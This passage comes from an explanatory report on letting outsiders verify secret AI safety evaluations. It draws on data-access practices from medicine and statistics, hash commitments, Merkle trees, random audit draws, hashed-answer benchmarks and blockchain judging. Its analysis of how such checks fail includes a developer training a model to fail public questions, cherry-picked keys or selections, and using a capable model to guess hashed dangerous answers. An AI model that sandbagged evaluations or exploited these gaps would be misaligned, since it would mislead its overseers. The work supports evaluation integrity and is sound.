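Outsiders can't inspect any hospital's reference answers, but they can compare results across hospitals. If all 41 models do badly at one site, it may have unusual patients, a different scanner or faulty outlines, and the organisers know which site to check. A single secret test doesn't allow this comparison. Several governments' AI institutes could use the same approach if each wrote its own questions on a dangerous subject, tested the same model and published only the scores. A large difference between the scores would suggest a problem with one of the tests, without any institute having to show the others its questions. Similar scores would be weaker evidence that the tests were sound if the institutes had hired the same experts or used the same AI model as a grader.

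The hard part of applying MedPerf's approach to AI safety evaluations is delivering the model. A developer using MedPerf gives its model to dozens of hospitals and has to trust them not to copy it. Leading AI companies usually guard their models too closely to do that.

### Where the comparison with AI tests breaks down

Patient data stay useful however many researchers read them, but a test question loses value each time someone sees it, because any reader might pass it on to a developer. If each of 20 readers had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the test, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent. A platform open to any qualified researcher would therefore soon ruin a test that evaluators wanted to reuse.

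An evaluator can reduce this risk by showing each reader a random part of the test. A reader who thoroughly checked 60 questions from the original FrontierMath, about a sixth of the total, would on average have found about 25 that needed correcting or removing. Epoch's early estimate of 5 per cent would have meant only three, so the reader could have seen that the estimate was clearly too low.

Trial sponsors can remove names and birth dates from patient records and keep most of the scientific value. Removing details doesn't work for a test question about growing a pathogen, because the dangerous details are the ones the reader needs to check. The rules on what may leave the secure server would also have to be stricter, because an explanation of why an answer is wrong often reveals the right one, whereas a table of average blood pressures doesn't identify any patient. A reader could publish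 the number of faulty questions and how much they changed the score, and give the explanations only to the evaluator.

Speed also matters more for AI. A drug may stay on the market for decades, so a check that takes eight months to begin can still be useful. Many AI models have successors within eight months, so an evaluator would need to approve its readers before the test and let them start when the results come in.

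AI tests are easier to check than clinical trials in one respect. An evaluator can store every answer a model gave and have someone else mark them all from scratch, whereas nobody can put the same patients through the same illness again. Re-marking the stored answers also avoids sending the questions to the developer again, which a new run through the developer's API would do.

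## How do statistical offices let outsiders check figures from confidential records?

Statistical offices use confidential records to calculate the figures they publish on jobs, prices and incomes. Companies and households answer the offices' surveys on the understanding that their answers will stay secret. The offices still let some outsiders work with the records, and there are ways to check a published result without showing the records to the person who doubts it.

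### The Five Safes

Many offices decide who gets access by asking five questions, which *The Five Safes* sets out:

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate, lawful and ethical use of the data?
- Safe people: will the users behave properly?
- Safe settings: does the workplace limit misuse and mistakes?
- Safe data: could the records themselves reveal something confidential?
- Safe outputs: could the results do so?

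An office can work on each question separately, but *Using the Five Safes* explains that it has to judge the answers together. A file that anyone can download must be harmless in itself, because the office can't control who uses it or where. Full tax records can't be harmless, and neither can a secret AI test, so whoever holds them has to be strict about the people, the place and the results.

Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, separate the project question from the other four. The project question is whether the benefit to society outweighs the loss of privacy, and much of both is impossible to measure. For a secret test, the benefit is that outsiders have more reason to believe the result, and the drawback is that more people have seen the questions.

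### From application to results in a US data centre

The United States has a network of secure labs, the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs), mostly on college campuses and in Federal Reserve Banks. Suppose an economist doubts a published study that used confidential Census Bureau records on small firms, and wants to check it.

An outside researcher applies through a website that 16 statistical agencies share. According to the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, at least two subject experts review each proposal, and other staff check that the data are available and that the results could be released safely. The researcher must show that public data would not be enough and that the project would benefit the bureau in at least one of thirteen ways. The bureau allows up to 12 weeks for a decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data*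 (2025) gives 12 to 24 weeks for applications across the system, and longer if outside bodies such as state governments must also agree.

The researcher then goes through a background check, which includes fingerprinting, an interview, and questions about where she has lived, worked and travelled. The check takes at least three to four months. She then swears an oath of confidentiality that binds her for life. FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) lists the maximum penalty for breaking it as a $250,000 fine and five years in prison.

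In the lab, the researcher works at a terminal with no hard drive and no internet connection, while the data stay on the bureau's servers. She can't bring in a laptop or take out handwritten notes. Outside the lab, she may not discuss uncleared results, even with her co-authors. She may use only the records her project needs, and casual browsing is illegal.

Before publishing anything, an outside researcher has to submit her results to the statistical office with a description of the sample behind each one, so that staff can check that no number depends on too few people or firms. Staff also track everything she has already released from the same sample, since someone could learn about a single firm by subtracting one harmless table from another. The review usually takes about six weeks, but it is quicker if she asks to release only the direction of each effect and whether it is statistically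 significant.

Altogether, she needs seven or eight months on top of the time for the analysis itself.

These rules protect the data well, but they give the bureau a lot of control over anyone who wants to check its work. The handbook says nobody has a right to access. A proposal must also support public trust in the bureau, and a cautious official could use that requirement to reject a hostile critic. Staff won't release results outside the approved project, so a researcher who finds an unrelated error may be unable to publish it. The bureau also keeps secret some of the numerical limits it uses to clear results.

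Agencies can also limit access or stop offering it. The US tax agency (IRS) accepted 25 of 114 proposals for its research programme in 2023, according to *A Secure Query System to Improve Access to Individual Income Tax Data* (O'Hara, Straus and colleagues, 2026). By June 2026, the programme had postponed its next round and the education statistics office had stopped taking new applications, according to NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026).

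### Having someone else rerun the code

The economist could avoid most of this if someone who already had access did the check for her. In France, a non-profit agency called cascad does this for studies based on confidential data. The data come from CASD, a secure centre that holds records from hundreds of sources, including the national statistics institute and the central bank.

A researcher asks cascad to certify a study. Once the official committee on statistical secrecy or another responsible authority agrees, a cascad reviewer gets the researcher's code and a copy of the same raw data in a separate secure environment. The reviewer recreates the researcher's software set-up, runs the code, and compares every number and curve with the published version. CASD reports more than 30 such certificates.

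Journals can also request a check. Pérignon explains in *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* that the American Economic Association's data editor first turned to cascad because he had no access to some French data. The agency, which Pérignon co-founded, has since done about 80 checks for that association and Britain's Royal Economic Society, many of them on data that the authors could share. It reports its findings, and the journal's data editor decides whether the paper passes. An approved researcher could do such checks in a US data centre. Researchers who use Census Bureau data there must leave behind code and a report detailed enough for another authorised researcher to repeat their main work for the bureau.

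Checks of this kind are fairly cheap. Pérignon cites an estimate, from a paper he co-wrote, that twelve leading economics journals would pay an average of $763 per paper if each had its own checking team and $330 if they shared one. Across several studies in economics and finance, only 14 to 52 per cent of attempts to reproduce published results succeeded, and missing materials and bugs caused most of the failures. In one project, 168 research teams answered the same six questions using the same 720 million financial transactions. Running their code again gave exactly the same results only 52 per cent of the time.

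Rerunning a study's code can't settle whether its conclusion is right. The rerun can fail even when the conclusion is correct, and faulty code usually makes the same mistake twice. *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification* cites the retracted Surgisphere paper in The Lancet as an example of what certification should prevent. Certification would help in such a case only if the certifier got the data from someone other than the author, as cascad does, because rerunning the code on a file of invented patients would still reproduce the published tables.

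An AI evaluator could let a certifier re-mark a model's stored answers in the evaluator's own offices. *More Context, Same Budget* (2026), an AI paper that tests a method for retrieving documents, used a similar check, in which an independent verifier recomputed its results from a sealed package. The package did not contain the original documents, and by the paper's own account the check was not equivalent to a full public replication. It supports the arithmetic but can't show that the answer key is right.

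### Verification servers

A computer can also do the checking. The office first publishes synthetic data, artificial records that a statistical model generates to resemble the real ones. Researchers analyze these, then submit a finding to a verification server, which tests whether it also holds in the real data. The server returns a limited answer and never shows them the real records.

In *Providing Access to Confidential Research Data Through Synthesis and Verification* (2017), Barrientos, Bolton and colleagues tried this with the personnel records of 3.5 million US federal employees. They asked whether minority employees earned at least 1 per cent less than white employees of the same sex with similar jobs, ages and education.

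For each question, the method divides the employees at random into 50 groups, calculates the pay gap in each, and counts the groups where the gap is at least 1 per cent. Each person belongs to one group, so changing one person's records can change the count by at most one. The server adds random noise to the count, usually less than 3 in either direction, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A number near 1 means the gap is very likely at least 1 per cent.

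The noise provides a guarantee called differential privacy. If two databases differ only in one person's records, the probability of getting any given answer from one is at most e^ε times the probability of getting it from the other. The researchers set ε to 1, so the factor is about 2.7. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

They also had access to the real data, so they could check the server's answers.

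| Group | Pay gap in synthetic data | Server's answer | Pay gap in real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 2.1% | 0.99 | 3.6% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native men | 0.6% | 0.76 | 1.9% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native women | 0.9% | 0.97 | 2.7% |
| Asian women | 1.1% | 0.42 | 1.0% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 0.003 | 0.3% |

The server was most useful for American Indian and Alaska Native women. The synthetic data put their gap just below 1 per cent, and the server correctly indicated that it was larger. Its result for the men was less certain, probably because they are a small part of the workforce and dividing them into 50 groups made each estimate unreliable.

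Every answer still reveals a little about the real records (Lin and Reiter, 2024, *Differentially Private Verification of Survey-Weighted Estimates*). These disclosures add up, so an office that limits the total disclosure eventually has to stop answering.

A validation server goes further and returns estimates from the real data. The Census Bureau offered this for two synthetic datasets through Cornell University until September 2022, according to *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* (2021). The IRS and the Urban Institute, a research organisation, are developing an automated server. Its first prototype dates from 2020–2021, and work on a third version is scheduled to run until 2029, according to *Safe Data Technologies*. Brookings' *Sharing more, protecting more* concludes from this project that training an agency's staff to run such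 a system matters at least as much as the technology.

Political decisions can also restrict these methods. On 4 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce banned "noise infusion" in all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, though the order doesn't apply to the IRS. Its main stated aim is accurate and objective information, according to the text reproduced in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) objects that the remaining methods, such as rounding figures or withholding them, are often less accurate. Brookings notes that the ban includes synthetic data. If it also covers verification servers, the two agencies can use neither the artificial records nor the noisy answers.

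An evaluator could also use a server to rescore a test when critics ask. On a test of 300 questions, adding noise of the size Barrientos and colleagues used would usually change the score by less than 1 percentage point, well below the standard error of 2.9 points at a score of 50 per cent. But the server would repeat any mistakes in the answer key, so somebody still has to read the questions.

### What protects an office's own figures

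Data centres mostly help people check research. They are too slow for checking a monthly jobs figure, because the office will have replaced it several times before an outsider gets access. For figures like this, offices rely on published methods, fixed release dates, limits on early access, and some legal independence from the government.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Statistical System* describes the directives that the White House budget office issues to US statistical agencies, including one on how to release figures to the public. Agencies announce release dates for the main economic figures well in advance, so a government can't delay bad news without people noticing. The president's economic advisers see the figures shortly before their release, but officials may not comment publicly until afterward. Britain's Office for National Statistics went further in 2017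 and stopped giving ministers early copies of its figures.

Legal independence is the weakest of these protections at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), because the president can remove its commissioner before the four-year term ends.

President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), on 1 August 2025. That morning, the BLS had reported weak job growth in July and sharply lowered its figures for May and June. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* quotes Trump's accusation that the numbers were "rigged". Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that he gave no evidence and that none has emerged.

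The president's side had a reasonable complaint about quality, since the revisions were very large and the bureau had been short of money for years under both parties. But large revisions are weak evidence of manipulation. The BLS publishes its first estimate before all the employers in its survey have replied, then updates it as more answers arrive, a process described in its published methods. The earlier, higher figures had also made Trump's first months in office look better. Each year, the bureau compares its survey with employers' unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly every job, so a large invented change would be hard to maintain.

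Commissioner McEntarfer's dismissal does not seem to have done much harm to the figures. A long-serving deputy ran the bureau, which went on to report job losses in several months. Trump first nominated a critic of the BLS to replace her, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. On 7 August 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the bureau in 2015. A few hours earlier, the BLS had published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's dismissal.

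This is good evidence that nobody was simply suppressing bad news, though it can't rule out subtler pressure. Mutikani also describes threats that don't involve changing a number. More than a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. A government shutdown left it without an unemployment rate for October 2025. The administration plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees, and Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears that they will include statisticians.

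An AI evaluator could easily copy the fixed release date. If it announced before a test when it would publish, neither a minister nor a developer could suppress the result unnoticed. If the developer sees the findings early, the evaluator could disclose how long the developer had the report and what changes it requested.

### A reading room for a secret AI test

An evaluator could let outsiders check the test questions in a supervised reading room modelled on statistical offices' data centres. Vetted critics would read a random sample of the questions, each with its reference answer, the model's answer and the mark the model received. They would work on the evaluator's machines, without internet access, and could publish only findings that the evaluator had cleared.

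The evaluator shouldn't choose the sample, since it could leave out the items it was least sure of. It could number every item and finalize the list, then let the critics draw numbers in front of witnesses.

Even a fairly small random sample can show whether a test is likely to have many faulty items. If a share *f* of the items is faulty, the chance that *s* randomly chosen items are all sound is about (1 − *f*)^*s*. With 5 per cent faulty, 60 items would all be sound only 4.6 per cent of the time, so if the critics find no faults in 60 items, an error rate above 5 per cent is unlikely. The exact chance is lower when the sample is a large part of the test, about 3 per cent for 60 items out of 300.

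This assumes that critics notice every fault. If they notice only a share *d* of faults, the chance of finding none rises to about (1 − *fd*)^*s*. The table shows how many items critics must check without finding a fault to make a given error rate unlikely, meaning that the chance of finding none at that rate is below 5 per cent.

| Error rate to rule out | Items to read if critics notice every fault | Items to read if they notice half |
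|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 29 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |

A check can be almost worthless if the reviewers miss most faults. FrontierMath's second reviewers found about 5 per cent of problems faulty, but the eventual figure was 42 per cent, so they caught about one faulty problem in eight. If similar reviewers found nothing wrong with 60 items, the true error rate could still be around 40 per cent.

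The organisers can estimate what share of errors the readers catch by planting some items with known errors. Ten such items would give only a rough estimate, because readers who caught eight might have a true detection rate anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

Another method is to have two critics read the same items independently. Suppose one finds eight faulty items, the other finds six, and four are on both lists. The second critic found half of the first critic's eight, so the second critic's six are probably about half of the total. That suggests 12 faulty items, two of which both critics missed. The true number is probably higher, since both critics will tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. A second reader also improves the check without exposing any more of the test.

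Some tests don't consist of separate items. Zero Energy, for example, is a single network, so its critics would read the logs of the model's runs. With 23 successful runs, they could plausibly read all of those logs.

### Choosing the critics

An evaluator that picks its own critics may pick friends, and a developer would have reason to prefer critics who were gentle with its own results. If anyone may volunteer, someone will do so to get the test questions.

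A better arrangement would be for an outside body, such as a national academy of sciences, to choose and pay the critics. At least one should have publicly doubted the evaluator's results. The evaluator could reject candidates on security grounds but would have to publish how many it rejected. The developer would have no veto, just as drug companies have none over YODA's decisions.

Some subjects may have few qualified readers. For example, many of the experts who can judge a question about dangerous pathogens may already have worked for the evaluator or a developer. Disclosing those ties is better than using readers who don't understand the questions.

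### Leaks and cleared findings

Checking a secret test unavoidably exposes some of it. Critics who read 60 items of a 300-item test see a fifth of the material. They would have to see a larger share of a smaller test. With 100 items, they would have to read 45 and find no errors to make an error rate of 5 per cent unlikely. A company running its own reading room also couldn't threaten anyone with prison, as the Census Bureau can, unless some other law covered the material, so it would have to rely on a contract and on the critics' reputations.

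The evaluator could watch for leaks by comparing later models' scores on items that critics had read with their scores on items that critics hadn't. With 60 read items, 240 unread items and scores around 50 per cent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. The comparison would reliably detect a leak only if it raised scores on the read items by about 20 points or more. Retiring the items that critics have read would be better, if the evaluator can replace them.

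Clearing the findings also gives the evaluator a chance to suppress criticism. The rules should allow it to remove dangerous details or anything that reveals an answer, but not a conclusion it dislikes. A standard form for reporting findings would help, much as US data centres give faster clearance to results that show only direction and significance. Critics could always publish how many items they read, how many they judged faulty, and what the model would have scored on the sound ones. They could also say if the evaluator withheld anything else. Unlike the data centres, the evaluator should also let critics report serious problems they weren't looking for.

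AISI already does a small part of this by having the NCSC review Zero Energy's design, but that review doesn't independently check the runs.

Even excellent critics could judge only the version of the test they read. If the evaluator had corrected or replaced some items after the model answered them, the critics might be checking a better test than the one that produced the score.

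## Can a published hash prove that the secret test was not changed?

An evaluator can guard against undisclosed changes to the secret test by publishing a commitment before testing begins. A commitment is a short string tied to the test's exact contents that doesn't reveal them. If the evaluator later shows critics a corrected version, it won't match the string.

### How a commitment works

The evaluator makes the published hash with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma in the file gives a very different one.

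A commitment combines the test with a random number before hashing:

*c* = *H*(*m*‖*r*)

Here *m* is the test, *r* is the random number, ‖ means joining the two end to end in a single file, *H* is the hash function, and *c* is the string the evaluator publishes. The evaluator keeps *m* and *r* secret. To open the commitment, it reveals both, and anyone can hash them and compare the result with *c*.

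A commitment must be hiding, meaning that nobody can learn anything about *m* from *c*, and binding, meaning that the evaluator can't find a different test and random number that give the same *c*. With SHA-256, finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, or ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues noted in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026) that the family of hash functions that includes SHA-256 was still unbroken. A cautious evaluator could publish two commitments made with unrelated hash functions, and would then have to break both to swap the test. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a similar approach for parties that trust different functions.

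The random number, called a salt, stops people from identifying the hashed data by guessing. If an evaluator published the hash of a multiple-choice answer without a salt, anyone could hash A, B, C and D and see which matched. A developer could also hash a question from its logs to learn whether that question was in the test. With a salt of 32 random bytes, anyone trying this would also have to guess the salt, which is as hard as guessing 256 coin tosses in a row.

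The commitment should cover everything that affects the score, including the reference answers, the scoring rules and the grading program. An evaluator that committed only to the questions could still change the answer key. The evaluator also has to keep the exact files, because one extra space would change the hash and make it look as if someone had tampered with the test. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, round a model's parameters to eight decimal places before hashing them, so that tiny differences in computer arithmetic don't change the hash.

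### A test with three questions

If the evaluator publishes a single hash of the whole test, it can't easily prove that one question is unchanged without revealing the rest. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the questions separately and then combining the hashes.

Take a test with questions *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, reference answers *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, and a separate salt for each. The evaluator first hashes each item along with its number:

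*L*₁ = *H*(1‖*q*₁‖*a*₁‖*r*₁)

*L*₂ = *H*(2‖*q*₂‖*a*₂‖*r*₂)

*L*₃ = *H*(3‖*q*₃‖*a*₃‖*r*₃)

It then hashes these results in pairs. The third has no partner, so the evaluator pairs it with itself, as Xu and colleagues do:

*N*₁ = *H*(*L*₁‖*L*₂)

*N*₂ = *H*(*L*₃‖*L*₃)

Finally, it hashes those two together to get the root:

*R* = *H*(*N*₁‖*N*₂)

The evaluator publishes *R* and the number of questions before the model takes the test. To open question 2 later, the evaluator reveals *q*₂, *a*₂ and *r*₂, and the hashes *L*₁ and *N*₂. A reader computes *L*₂, combines it with *L*₁ to get *N*₁, and combines that with *N*₂. If the result equals *R*, this is the question and answer the evaluator committed to. If the evaluator had changed the answer, *L*₂ would be different, and so would every hash computed from it.

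The reader learns nothing about questions 1 and 3, because their salts are still secret. If all three questions shared one salt, opening question 2 would reveal it, and anyone could then test guesses about the other two. *Trust but Verify* (2021), which applies Merkle trees to transport data, also uses a separate random value for each item. *PrivaDE* (2025), a proposal for data marketplaces, numbers the items, which stops the evaluator from passing off one question as another when applied to a test.

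To check one item in a 1,200-question test, the reader would need 11 extra hashes, which total a few hundred bytes. Instead of using a hash tree, an evaluator can also publish the full list of item hashes, which is still a small file.

Critics in a reading room could use the root to check that they were reading the committed version. Rajore and colleagues propose giving the same commitment to the auditors who examine the test and the developers whose models take it. A match doesn't show that the model answered those questions, so the critics should also compare the questions with the run's logs. Rajore and colleagues suggest a stronger check, in which a zero-knowledge proof or an enclave shows that the evaluation used the committed test.

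### Commit now, reveal later

Anthropic already uses published hashes to commit to reports of software vulnerabilities that its models find. Describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so Carlini and colleagues published hashes of their reports instead. They promised to reveal each report within 135 days of telling the people responsible for the software. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 hashes (Anthropic, 2026).

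If Anthropic withdraws a commitment, the hash stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. This makes it harder to drop a mistaken finding quietly, and an evaluator's list of commitments could work the same way. The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. To be sure of a date, a reader needs a copy of the ledger that someone else saved at the time.

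Mathematicians used a similar sequence for First Proof, a set of ten research questions that they had solved but not published. According to Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, they released the questions on 5 February 2026 and the solutions on 13 February. In between, they kept the encrypted solutions online, which made it harder to change them after seeing AI models' answers. But with some common encryption methods, a determined person can prepare a file that decrypts to two different texts with two different keys. Publishing a salted hash of the solutions as well would prevent that.

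### Choosing which questions to open

Critics in a reading room could draw the questions at random in front of witnesses, but everyone else would have to trust the people in the room. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a protocol, called NoCherry, that lets anyone check the draw:

1. The evaluator salts and hashes each item, signs the list of hashes, and sends it to several independently run servers.
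2. Each server records when the list arrived and rejects it if it is too late for the draw.
3. A few seconds later, a network run by many organisations publishes a fresh random number. None of them can predict or control it alone.
4. A fixed formula combines that number with the hash of the list to select the items.
5. The evaluator reveals the selected items, and readers repeat the calculation. Any selected item that it fails to reveal should count as faulty.

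The chance of catching a problem is calculated the same way as in a reading room. If 10 of 1,000 items are faulty and the draw selects 100, it misses all 10 about 35 per cent of the time.

A dishonest evaluator could improve those odds by making more than one selection. Reordering the items or changing the salts produces a new hash, and therefore a new selection. If the evaluator registered five such lists and published only the most favourable one, its chance of escaping detection would rise to 88 per cent.

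To prevent this, whoever relies on the audit chooses a name for the audit in advance and specifies which servers must confirm it. Each server accepts only one list under that name. After the draw, the auditor asks the servers directly which list they hold, so the evaluator can't abandon an unlucky draw and blame a technical fault. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest. Somebody must also tie the evaluator's signing key to a known institution, since anyone can create as many new keys as they like. However, a real fault at one server can make an honest evaluator fail the audit.

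So far, Karamuk and colleagues have tested the protocol with three servers in their own set-up, and they plan to use it for a video benchmark run by several institutions. Committing to 100,000 items took only a fifth of a second on a laptop.

Once a question has been opened, it can't be used in later rounds. The same is true of retired questions in Wohnig and colleagues' scheme, which also combines commitments with random openings. If an evaluator opened 60 questions of a 300-question test after every round and didn't replace them, none would be left after five rounds.

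The evaluator also cannot publicly reveal questions about dangerous pathogens, but it could use a public random number to select some of them and show those only to vetted critics. Outsiders could then check that the selection was fair, although they would have to trust the critics about the contents.

### A key that generates 1,200 questions

Some tests can replace questions that are no longer usable with almost no effort. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) is a test of the calculations that hospital physicists make, such as setting the dose of a radiotherapy beam. Ten programs write the questions by filling in clinical details at random, and code based on the official protocols computes the answers. Nusrat has published the programs and 600 practice questions. The same programs generate the 1,200 test questions, using starting numbers derived from a secret 32-byte key.

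Nusrat also published a SHA-256 hash, beginning 87b79441, that fixes the numbers and other details in all 1,200 questions. Separate hashes of the software fix the wording and the grader. If Nusrat later released the key, anyone could regenerate the whole test and check it against these hashes.

Outsiders can judge this test much better than FrontierMath, because they can generate as many similar questions as they like and check the answers. The published hash commits the test's makers to the part outsiders can't see.

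If the test questions leak from a company that hosts a model, Nusrat can choose a new key, generate 1,200 fresh questions and publish a new commitment. The paper reports no leak so far. A new key would protect against memorised answers, but developers could still use the public programs to produce unlimited practice material.

The commitment also doesn't show how Nusrat chose the key. A dishonest evaluator could try many keys and keep one whose questions a favoured model happened to answer well. An evaluator could rule this out by committing to a key before a public random number is released, then generating the questions from both.

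Nusrat found faults in the test after the models had taken it. Some questions about radiation shielding misstated a rule from an official report, and some left out a factor needed for the answer. Nusrat kept the original grading and reported how much the faults mattered. Twelve answers from six models had been marked wrong even though they followed the official report. Accepting them would raise Gemini 4 Argon's score on the calculation questions from 99.5 to 100 per cent. The next version will include the corrections. Evaluators should handle mistakes in a committed test this way, because readers can see both the original result and the effect of correcting it.

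### Public questions with hashed answers

In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposes a different use of hashes for tests on subjects such as bioterrorism. The questions are public, but the answers appear only as hashes. Anyone with a model can ask it the questions, hash its answers and compare the results with the published hashes, much as a website checks a password. Developers can therefore test their models without sending them to an evaluator, and nobody has to publish a list of dangerous answers.

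Several experts write the questions, and an auditor assembles the test without seeing any answers. Each expert hashes the answers to their own questions and sends the questions and hashes to the auditor. The auditor then passes the questions, without the hashes, to the other experts, who answer only the ones they are confident about and hash their answers in the same way. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or for which the hashes differ, and publishes the rest.

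This method can catch errors without collecting the answers in one place, and a similar step might have caught many of the faults in FrontierMath. It can miss errors when experts share a misconception. It can also discard good questions when two experts write the same answer in different forms and so seem to disagree.

Hashmarks require exact answers because comparing hashes gives no partial credit. A correct answer with one extra letter fails just as a nonsensical one does. Bricman suggests asking for a chemical's standard name, or for its structure in SMILES, a notation that describes molecules as text. SMILES can describe one molecule in several ways, so the question would have to specify a standard form. Hashmarks therefore suit short factual questions, but they can't test whether a model can plan an experiment or explain why one failed.

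The answers also have to be hard to guess. Each question serves as the salt for its own answer, which stops an attacker from reusing one set of precomputed hashes for every question. But the salt is public, so the attacker can still test guesses on each question separately. Bricman's defence is a deliberately slow hash function that needs a lot of memory. With the suggested settings, one processor core can check about one guess per minute. The table shows how long it would take to try every answer on a list.

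| Possible answers | One core | 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 10,000 | 7 days | 10 minutes |
| 1 million | 1.9 years | 17 hours |
| 1 billion | 1,900 years | 1.9 years |

A slow hash protects an answer well if an attacker would have to search a billion possibilities. It barely protects the name of a common chemical, because an attacker could try a list of 10,000 names that would probably include it.

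A capable model can shorten the search by suggesting likely answers. If a model gives the right answer only 2 per cent of the time, 100 independent attempts have an 87 per cent chance of including it, and checking them all against the hash would take less than two hours on one core. Bricman acknowledges this weakness and argues that such a model already has some of the knowledge. That is partly true, but without the published hash, the attacker could not reliably tell which guess was right. The problem has become more serious since 2023 because models have improved.

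Revealing only the total number of correct answers wouldn't solve this. As Bricman points out, an attacker could change one answer at a time and see whether the total fell.

Hashmarks also don't let outsiders check a score that a developer reports. A company could claim that its model had failed a test it had passed, or use the public questions to train the model to fail. The questions might also draw attention to dangerous topics. Bricman suggests adding less sensitive questions to hide which ones matter, but that makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10 per cent of the questions were dangerous, a model could score 90 per cent without answering any of the dangerous ones.

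There is little sign that anyone has adopted hashmarks, though private use is possible. Bricman's paper includes no results from a model, and Karamuk and colleagues leave hashmarks out of their 2026 survey of related methods.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A published hash with a reliable date supports the claim that the evaluator fixed the test in advance, but it doesn't show that the test is good. Carlini and colleagues say of their own hashed files that "they could be empty". If Epoch had published a hash of FrontierMath in 2024, the original problems, including those with errors, would still have matched it in 2026.

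The hash would also have matched if OpenAI had trained on every problem, because copying or leaking a file doesn't change its hash. A published hash therefore provides no evidence about who has seen the test.

A single commitment also doesn't show that the evaluator made no others. An evaluator could commit to ten different tests, run a model on all of them, and reveal only the one with the highest score. Luck would inflate that score, just as it inflates the best of a developer's many tries. Readers need a complete, numbered list of the evaluator's commitments, with an explanation for each test it never reveals.

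The score could be false too, because a hash of the questions doesn't cover the model's answers. The evaluator can partly fix this by publishing a hash of the answers before marking them, and a hash of the marks before anyone calculates a total. Later changes would be detectable. If ChemoCentryx had published a hash of its locked Tavneos database, the FDA could have discovered that the version it received was different. But an evaluator could still invent the answers from the start and publish a hash of those.

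A published hash also can't show that a test like Zero Energy was set up correctly. AISI could have published a hash of the files used to build the network. If the setup error was already in those files, they would have matched the hash with the error included. If someone introduced the error later, the files would still have matched the hash, but the models would have attacked a different network from the one the files described.

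### Putting the scores on a blockchain

Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose recording commitments on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to change. Their protocol is for tests in which one AI model judges another's answers, and it commits to the judge's score, not to the test questions.

The judge scores an answer without knowing which model wrote it, then records a hash of the score and a salt on the ledger. The system reveals the model's identity only after the judge has recorded the hash. The judge then submits its score and salt, and a program on the ledger checks them against the hash. Without the salt, anyone could quickly work out the score from the hash by trying every possible score.

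To show that identity matters, Pardasani and Singh had seven models judge answers from three models on 58 questions, with and without naming the model that wrote each answer. Only three of the 36 judge-author comparisons in the overall results are significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about two. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of bias, although some of the differences look large. On questions about the international competition over computer chips, for example, one judge gave a model's answers 7 points more when the model was named. Hiding the names is sensible anyway.

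The ledger can show that the judge committed to a score before the official reveal, but not that the judge still didn't know who the author was. The operator could have passed on the name privately, or, as Pardasani and Singh concede, the judge might have recognised the author's style. The protocol also can't rule out that the questions are faulty, that the developer has seen them, or that the operator has run the whole procedure several times under different identities.

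A public blockchain could at least provide a date that no single evaluator controls. The pilot didn't test this, because it used Anvil, a tool that software developers use to simulate an Ethereum-style ledger, usually on their own computers. An evaluator could also get a reliable date without a blockchain by sending its 64-character hash to a journal, several rival institutes and one of its critics the day before the test.

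A company could commit to a false score as easily as to a true one. The method would therefore do little to reduce the work of independent researchers who retest models to check companies' claims, although Pardasani and Singh expect it to.

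## Can a mathematical proof show that the claimed model earned the score?

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model earned the claimed score. It first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then proves that the committed model, given specific inputs, produced outputs that earn that score. A developer can publish a hash of a false score, but it can't produce a valid proof that the model earned it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

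Such a proof system needs three properties. An honest developer can always produce a proof that passes, a dishonest developer has almost no chance of producing a passing proof of a false statement, and the proof reveals nothing about the hidden data except that the statement is true.

### Checking a calculation without repeating it

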